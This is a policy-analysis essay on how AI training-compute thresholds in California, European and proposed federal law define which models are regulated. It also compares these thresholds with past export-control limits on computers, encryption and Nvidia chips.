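Forecasters in 2025 expected the number of models above the compute cutoffs to grow quickly. Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% ranges). They also expected the number of new models crossing each cutoff to rise every year.

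Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A government institute might examine 15 models a year with some care, but if it had a hundred to examine, it would have to rely on the developers' own reports.

The number of models above the European cutoff of 10^25 is already growing, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. The count above 10^26 is much harder to check because leading laboratories rarely publish their compute. Forecasters have to infer it from chips, prices and performance, so a laboratory that trains unusually efficiently will appear to have used more compute than it did.

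### McCandlish's statement

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, had used less than 10^26 operations, in some cases considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, includes his explanation that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He expected progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

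McCandlish's statement supports Hooker's argument where the reply to her was strongest. Her examples were small models that overtook the previous year's large ones, whereas he was describing models that were at the frontier when they came out. He concluded that a law that relies only on the 10^26 compute threshold can miss capable models, and said this was why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside regulation.

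The figure is less informative about which models the laws cover, because McCandlish named none and gave no individual totals. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that, according to a follow-up post, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run, which California's law also counts. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the phrase "most of the Claude models" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the cutoff. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of some Claude Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that several of them were below 10^26. Even a careful outside estimate can therefore put a model on the wrong side of the cutoff.

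If a Claude model is below SB 53's compute cutoff, Anthropic has no duty under the law to publish a transparency report at release or to report a critical safety incident involving it. But a single model above the cutoff, even one still in training, makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue puts it in the upper tier. It would then have duties for that model but none for its models below the cutoff.

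Whether an Anthropic model exceeds 10^26 could also depend on how the company counts compute. Developers often build a new version by training an old one further, and California adds the compute of the earlier stages to the total. It is unclear from McCandlish's statement whether his figures include earlier generations of a model. It is also unclear whether they include the compute used to generate synthetic data with a larger model, which the European guidelines tell developers to count.

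The table compares the training compute of some well-known models with the two cutoffs. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (American states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
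| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 (2025) | over 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Not public | No, on Anthropic's figures |

Anthropic has an interest in McCandlish's claim because it is campaigning for a lower threshold, but the claim is consistent with what the company said before the campaign began. In March 2025 Anthropic corrected the business professor Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025). McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure also puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because laboratories keep these totals secret from competitors.

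The statement weakens the assumption that a frontier laboratory will cross the line with nearly every new model. It doesn't establish that other laboratories' models are also below the line. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see their figures and believes its own training is more efficient. Nor does the statement refute Epoch AI's forecast of ten models by 2026, because other developers could have built them.

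Anthropic publishes safety test results with its main releases, and did so before SB 53 existed. If most of its 2026 models were below the cutoff, California did not require it to publish results for those models, so one can't count those publications as an effect of the law. European rules may have required some of them, and the company's own policy may explain all of them.

### The argument over 10^25

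Anthropic's preferred remedy is a lower compute threshold. According to McCandlish, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it published its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the American federal government. The framework proposes covering developers whose models require more than 10^25 operations and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

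Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a much lower revenue threshold of about $100 million, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, as examples for discussion. The newer proposal covers smaller models, but its higher revenue threshold exempts more companies. It also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

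The most important change may be in which models a covered developer has to study. Every six months, it would have to publish a report on the risks from all the models it offers to outside users and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Compute would help decide which companies have duties, but not which of their models this report covers. A laboratory with one large model could not leave out another model it offers to outside users just because that model was trained with little compute. This would restore part of what SB 53 lost between July and September 2025.

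The framework became a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft represents the June proposals (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, because the government could intervene only against an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

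David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, objected to the draft's scope. In a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's proposed threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued that compliance costs could favour established companies over smaller rivals, because better-funded organisations can absorb them more easily.

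McCandlish's post, four days later, undercuts 10^27 as a general description of the frontier. If a model can push the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, then 10^25 is within a factor of ten of the frontier. Sacks may still be right about the largest training runs. Their claims are partly about different things, since Sacks is describing how much compute leading models use and McCandlish is describing how little a leading model can need.

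Sacks's point about small companies depends on the second half of Anthropic's definition. At the H100 prices used above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would have no obligations under the framework, however large its model. Sacks's word "eventually" is therefore important, since more companies will meet the definition as the AI market grows.

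The framework also leaves open whether a company that modifies an open model inherits the compute used to train the original. The answer would matter a great deal, because many software companies sell products based on modified open models. If they inherit that compute, a company with more than $500 million in AI revenue could be covered after a few days of fine-tuning, and Sacks's prediction looks plausible. If only the company's own compute counts, as in California, most of them would not be covered. I expect a careful bill to count only the company's own compute, since a company that made only a small change has little to report about how the original was trained.

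### The bills in Congress

Congress has not settled on how to define scope. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the familiar cutoff of 10^26 operations, with no revenue test. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, puts more weight on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes tiered duties that increase with size, including independent audits and continuing risk assessments. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

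A company's size is an imperfect guide to how capable its models are. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open models of its time and came from a fairly small company, while a very large company may train only mediocre models. A law that covers only large companies with highly capable models would miss DeepSeek, and a law based on size alone would make the large company run tests that are unlikely to find much.

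Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act, and two stronger bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models. The scope cutoff would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because advanced models would need approval before release, while a developer just below the cutoff could release its model at once.

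None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress adopted a cutoff of 10^25 operations, California's definition would still apply, and the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could have duties under federal law but not under California's.

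## Do laboratories train models to stay below the cutoffs?

California's law places additional duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer near that cutoff has a reason to train slightly less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objected that the EU's cutoff rewards providers for getting models under the line without necessarily making them less dangerous. Nobody has publicly shown that a laboratory has limited a model's training to stay below a cutoff, and the best-known case of a laboratory training a smaller model has a commercial explanation.

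Near the line, avoidance would cost very little. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a cut from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations multiplies the avoidable part of a model's error by

0.9^(−0.15) ≈ 1.016

or an increase of 1.6%. Halving the compute from 2 × 10^26 would raise it by 11%. A laboratory might accept the first loss to escape a reporting duty, but the second could cost it customers. If laboratories are avoiding the law, we should therefore see small cuts that end just below a cutoff. A model far below the cutoff probably has some other explanation.

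### A test from tax economics

If laboratories were avoiding a compute cutoff, there would be more models than expected just below it and fewer just above. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the standard method economists use to look for this pattern. They developed it to study taxes, where people have a reason to report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. The paper distinguishes kinks from notches. In tax terms, a kink changes the rate on each additional dollar, while a notch makes the total tax jump. A compute cutoff is a notch, because exceeding it by a single operation brings all the duties at once.

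*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) applies the test to public procurement in Colombia, where a contract's estimated value helps determine whether it must go to tender. The researchers count contracts in narrow bins on both sides of the threshold, then fit a smooth curve to the bins further away, where manipulation is unlikely. The curve estimates how many contracts would fall near the threshold if nobody had manipulated the values.

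The table does the same for AI models around the American cutoff. All the counts are invented.

| Training compute (× 10^25) | Expected models | Observed models |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | 14 | 14 |
| 5.0–6.3 | 13 | 13 |
| 6.3–7.9 | 12 | 12 |
| 7.9–10 | 11 | 19 |
| 10–12.6 | 10 | 4 |
| 12.6–15.8 | 9 | 7 |
| 15.8–20 | 8 | 8 |
| 20–25 | 7 | 7 |

There are 8 more models than expected below the cutoff (19 − 11) and 8 fewer than expected above it ((10 − 4) + (9 − 7)). This match suggests that developers scaled back eight models to stay below the cutoff.

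That reading needs a further check, since laboratories might stop just short of 10^26 for an unrelated reason, such as the size of the blocks in which they buy computing time. The Colombian researchers repeat their test on types of contract that have no value limit, where the pattern should not appear. For AI, one could repeat the test at 5 × 10^25, a number with no legal meaning, or on models trained before anyone had proposed a cutoff.

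### Why the test is hard to run on AI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on AI training compute. The main obstacle is that laboratories keep their figures secret. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 operations, and could not rule out that another 22 were too. It had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33. Where developers had published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI checked this method against known cases, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would move a model by more than three rows in the table above and hide the pattern.

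There are also too few models near the American cutoff to tell whether laboratories are deliberately staying below it. Only two models on Epoch AI's list had a numerical estimate of training compute above 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI called one of those estimates speculative.

Even official figures might mislead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Because the European Commission tolerates a 30% error, a developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. Reported figures could therefore cluster just below the cutoff because developers estimated low, even if none of them changed what they trained.

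The EU's AI Office is probably in the best position to try to answer this question. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources they used and provide that information on request. Open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt, but their makers often publish parameter and token counts, which anyone can use to calculate compute. An attempt would still be early, since the Commission has only been able to impose fines since August 2026.

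The little evidence available suggests that avoidance isn't widespread at the European cutoff. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to cross it. Smaller developers seldom mention the law. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million model, dataset and application descriptions on Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes, and found only about 1,500 references to the AI Act. Some developers stated that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. This shows that a few care which category they are in, but not that they trained anything differently.

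### Getting more from each counted operation

A developer who wanted to stay below a cutoff could do so without settling for a weaker model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several techniques that save training compute, and the laws are inconsistent about how these techniques count toward the cutoffs.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. Under the European guidelines, developers should count the compute spent generating private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

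Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The teacher then writes 2 trillion tokens of private training text, at two operations per parameter per token, and a student with 50 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens that include this text. The student's total is

(2 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12) + (6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

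which is below the European line, although the student has learned from a model almost five times above it.

A company that also sells the teacher has to evaluate it. Pistillo and Villalobos worry more about an "incognito" teacher that never reaches the market, because whether it gets evaluated then depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. New York's original RAISE Act partly addressed this problem by covering expensive distilled models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the amended law's scope as identical to California's apart from a few qualifiers, which suggests the legislature dropped the distillation clause.

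Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, for example by having it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. None of the regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty tied to this compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of it than usual can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Gains then generally level off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times more can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

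On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26, but each answer would be expensive. Such a model normally needs about 10^11 operations per token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A thousandfold increase brings this to 10^17. The developer has saved about 10^26 operations in training, so the saving is gone after

10^26 / 10^17 = 10^9

or a billion answers. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would get there in ten days. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the technique may not pay for this reason, and as a way to avoid regulation it makes little sense for a popular chatbot. It makes more sense for a few difficult, valuable tasks. Unfortunately these could include finding a way into a computer network, which is the sort of ability that evaluators most want to test.

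Compute savings from better algorithms are the hardest for a law to count. The European guidelines exclude compute used for exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. This is sensible because one experiment may improve a dozen later models, but it leaves out a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites reporting that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, with less going to final training runs and to serving users.

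A company can also start from somebody else's model. Adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the enlarged version saves 20% to 76% of the compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The European guidelines count the compute behind reused weights, subject to the one-third rule for modifications, while California counts only the compute the company itself used. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes researchers who combined six open models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark. It is unclear how a cutoff would apply to the combination. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o itself took only 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so beating it does not show that combined models can match one trained above 10^26.

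### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

All these techniques also save money, and some are older than the laws. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described distillation in 2015. By 2020 other researchers had used it to shrink Google's language model BERT by 40%, three years before the 10^26 cutoff appeared in a policy paper.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a leading laboratory using less training compute than before. Each earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less. Epoch AI explains that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, had become a better investment than more initial training. With new methods for training models to reason, a model could match the performance of a much larger one with about a tenth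 of the initial training. As an illustration, a model with a $20 million initial run and $2 million of the new post-training could perform as well as an older-style model whose initial run cost $200 million.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI does not mention regulation. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again once OpenAI had learned to scale up the new methods.

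This account is an inference, and OpenAI does not appear to have given its own reasons. People at the laboratories have mostly talked about engineering and cost. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, records Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying that it needed more computing power than any single cluster could supply. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that its training involved no larger model, which rules out a hidden teacher in that case. McCandlish, also of Anthropic, credited better algorithms for the Claude models that fell below 10^26 in 2026. Anthropic is also campaigning for a lower cutoff, which would be odd if it had trained those models to escape the present one.

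The dates also make it unlikely that OpenAI limited GPT-5's training compute to avoid a cutoff. When GPT-5 came out, President Trump had already revoked the executive order and California had not yet passed SB 53, so no American compute cutoff was in force. OpenAI might have anticipated one, but if Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 is right, both models were below the American cutoff anyway. However, tmychow says in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's initial training compute, which would put it at about 2 × 10^26, above the cutoff. Europe's duties began the month GPT-5 came out, but to escape them the model would have had to use less than a sixth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5.

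A laboratory may train a smaller model both because it is the better investment and because it avoids some paperwork, so outsiders could not tell from one model whether the paperwork had affected the decision. They might be able to tell from many models if the training compute clustered just below the cutoff, since saving money gives a laboratory no particular reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

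### Testing without a duty

Falling below a cutoff has the same legal effect whether or not the developer intended it. Below 10^25 operations, a developer in Europe is exempt from the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model, though it can voluntarily sign up to the relevant parts of the code of practice. Between 10^25 and 10^26, the European duties still apply, but much of the resulting information goes to the AI Office. California's duty to publish does not apply in that range, so outside researchers may lose more than the regulator does when a model falls below the American cutoff.

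System cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, give some idea of what companies do when the law doesn't require it. The table compares five models released before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The DeepSeek figure was calculated earlier from the model's published size and data, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute | Published tests for dangerous capabilities at release? |
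|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

Which company made a model is a better guide to its published safety testing than how much compute the model used. xAI published no system card with Grok 3, the largest of the five, while OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 for dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, and published the results. Anthropic covered Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in a single card, although their training compute may fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 cutoff. It tested both for dangerous capabilities, but its long assessment of whether a model might deceive people or pursue its own goals focused on Opus 4. Anthropic was evidently giving its larger model more attention before any American law required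 it.

Five models are too few to show how laboratories behave in general, and companies can change a voluntary practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. That definition did not come from a statute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.1 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so a similar model released in Europe today would probably need a systemic-risk evaluation, even if its developer did not consider it a frontier model.

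## What did engineers do when export controls defined chips by number?

Chipmakers have openly designed products to fit the numerical limits in American export law, though it is unclear whether laboratories train smaller models to avoid compute cutoffs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of fast AI chips to China. A month later Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, announced a version of its A100 that fell just outside the legal definition. The United States had earlier set numerical limits on exports of computers and encryption, and engineers responded to the two very differently.

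### Computers outgrew their limit

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines could help design weapons. The rules measured power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit for civilian buyers from 195 in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, 28,000 in 2000 and 190,000 in 2002. On average, the limit doubled about once a year.

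Officials based the limit largely on what companies were about to sell. According to *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative arm, the government chose 28,000 because it expected a computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. The 2002 limit reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO found that the official justification for that increase focused on whether such computers were available, and it asked for a more thorough analysis.

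The 2000 audit called the controls "ineffective" because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. People had already built clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit. One cluster pictured in the audit was in India, a country subject to the limit. The rating was also a poor measure of performance because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and didn't reflect how fast the machine could fetch data from memory.

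The limit probably did little to encourage clustering. Clusters were much cheaper than supercomputers, and American military researchers had been combining computers since the 1960s. A congressional committee did find that Chinese users were clustering weaker machines to get more power, but universities that the export controls didn't affect were doing the same. The limit may still have caused some difficulty, because officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build.

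### Encryption software kept its limit

American rules also limited the strength of encryption in exported software until 2000. The best-known limit was 40 bits for the key that scrambles a message, which allows about a trillion (2^40) possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The longer RSA keys that two computers use to agree on a secret had a separate limit of 512 bits, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015). Engineers complied by adding deliberately weak "export" modes to SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, alongside the strong ones.

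The weak modes outlasted the rules by at least 15 years. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called FREAK that exploited them. The attacker intercepts a browser's request for a secure connection and changes it to a request for the export mode. The server responds with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it did not request one, but several widely used programs accepted it. The attacker then works out the key's prime factors and can read or alter the traffic. A collaborator of the researchers factored such a key in only hours on rented computers. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the export mode.

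A similar attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that it affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. After a week of computation, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, which came with Apache, a web server program. Apache's developers had added it in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the export rules. Developers were still building support for the old legal category into new software, and security researchers later had to find and repair the damage.

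### The A800 and the H800

The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that met two criteria at once. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also needed a processing performance of at least 4,800, where

processing performance = bit length × TOPS

TOPS means trillions of operations per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 16 × 312 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the limit.

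Nvidia needed to miss only one criterion, so it cut the transfer rate, which weakened its chips less than cutting processing performance would have. The A800 had the same processing performance as the A100 but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia cut the rate of its newer H100 from 900 to 400 to make the H800. Chinese companies could then buy, without a licence, a chip with more than three times the threshold for processing performance.

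The slower links did matter. Engineers train a large model on thousands of chips that each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting for those results. But good software can prevent much of this waiting by giving the chips other work while the results are in transit.

### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 the government dropped the transfer criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought every data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more under control, including the A800 and H800. To stop companies from selling smaller chips that customers could combine, the bureau also introduced a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area:

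performance density = processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

The controls now extended to chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, and to chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. Sellers of some of the weaker chips could notify the government instead of obtaining a full licence. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quotes the bureau's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

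Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the controls would still have applied. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 and disabled many of its processing units, which lowered the performance without reducing the area. It also made a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored about 4,707, 2% below the limit for chips not meant for data centres.

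The table shows how each rule applied to Nvidia's data-centre chips. The density figures use chip areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others.

| Chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Controlled by 2022 criteria? | Controlled by 2023 criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
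| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia gave the H20 the full transfer rate between chips, 900 gigabytes a second, that it had cut from the H800, because the export controls no longer limited that rate. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better at running models than you would expect from its processing score.

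In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips with similar memory or transfer rates. By August it had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy further and began to consider applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a processing performance of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, both qualify for this review. Like the 28,000 MTOPS limit in 2000, the new processing limit is just above the performance of an existing product.

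### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-documented research response to the chip rules is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on H800s and released in December 2024. Its engineers described the model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), several of them connect three design choices to the H800's slower links.

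During training, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual calculations between chips, so they must exchange data very often. The engineers developed a schedule called DualPipe, in which chips send data for one batch of text while calculating on another. They also fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards to make up for the slower links inside it.

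A fourth choice changed the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its specialised parts, or "experts". The experts are spread over many servers, so a token that needs eight of them might otherwise have to travel to eight servers. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, explains that the engineers limited each token to four servers. The network between servers therefore restricts which experts the model can combine.

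Only some of this is clearly a response to export controls. The best example is avoiding tensor parallelism, which depends on the links that Nvidia slowed down. The four-server limit is a weaker example because it reduces traffic between servers. The chip rule did not slow that network, so an H100 cluster would have the same bottleneck. Nvidia's standard H100 server also comes with eight network cards of the same speed, so DeepSeek might have installed them anyway.

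DeepSeek's engineers did overcome most of the handicap. The technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Zhao and colleagues put the work at about 250 billion operations per token. Each chip therefore performed

(2.5 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13) / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.9 × 10^14

operations a second, or about 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak. That is close to the 40% one might expect from a training run on unrestricted H100s. The comparison flatters DeepSeek somewhat, because it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high.

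The model's low cost came more from its design than from the chip's slower links. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters and needs almost ten times as many operations. DeepSeek had already used the mixture-of-experts design and a memory-saving method called multi-head latent attention in its previous model, and its stated aims were cheaper training and more efficient use. The French company Mistral, which could buy any chip Nvidia made, had released a mixture-of-experts model in 2023.

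The controls may still have affected these choices. DeepSeek trained the previous model on H800s too, so the earlier date doesn't rule out a response to the 2022 rule. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. A company that expects to have few chips has a good reason to study efficiency, whatever the speed of their links. However, nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s.

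DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million covers 2.788 million chip-hours, including later stages of training, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the design. Those costs would be the most useful for judging how the controls affected its research.

### From chips to safety research

Chips are an unusually good place to look for engineering around a legal definition. Nvidia publishes its specifications, so anyone can see that the H20 falls 1.3% below a threshold. Nvidia also had a strong incentive to stay below the limits, because China and the other restricted countries had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. A laboratory that crosses a training-compute cutoff can still sell its model, so laboratories will probably put less effort into staying below the cutoff than Nvidia put into staying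 below the chip limits.

The chip rules are also poor evidence about how legal definitions affect safety research, because they neither require anyone to study a model's dangers nor exempt anyone from doing so. DeepSeek-V3 was released without published dangerous-capability tests, but so was Grok 3, whose developer, xAI, faced no export limits on the chips it could buy.

Chip limits may indirectly affect which models laboratories must test. They make efficient training more valuable to Chinese companies, which could increase the number of strong models that fall below the compute cutoffs, as DeepSeek-V3 does. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers elsewhere can use them too.

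### Publish, or apply for a licence

Export controls can affect safety research more directly when they apply to AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the first export controls on model weights, or trained parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A company would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The terms were easier for 18 close allies.

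The rule exempted published weights, however much compute was used to train them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a company's duties could depend on what a competitor published. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That left no time to measure an effect on research.

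The exemption followed long-standing American export law, which excludes published information and "fundamental research" from its controls. Research is "fundamental" if scientists ordinarily publish and share the results widely and have not accepted restrictions on them for commercial or national-security reasons. The exclusion doesn't cover equipment, so a university can publish a paper on training methods but can't ship an H100 to China without a licence.

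Export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the new China licence requirement in the 2022 chip rule did not apply to these cases. A Chinese researcher at an American university therefore didn't need that licence to work with the covered technology, although other controls could still apply.

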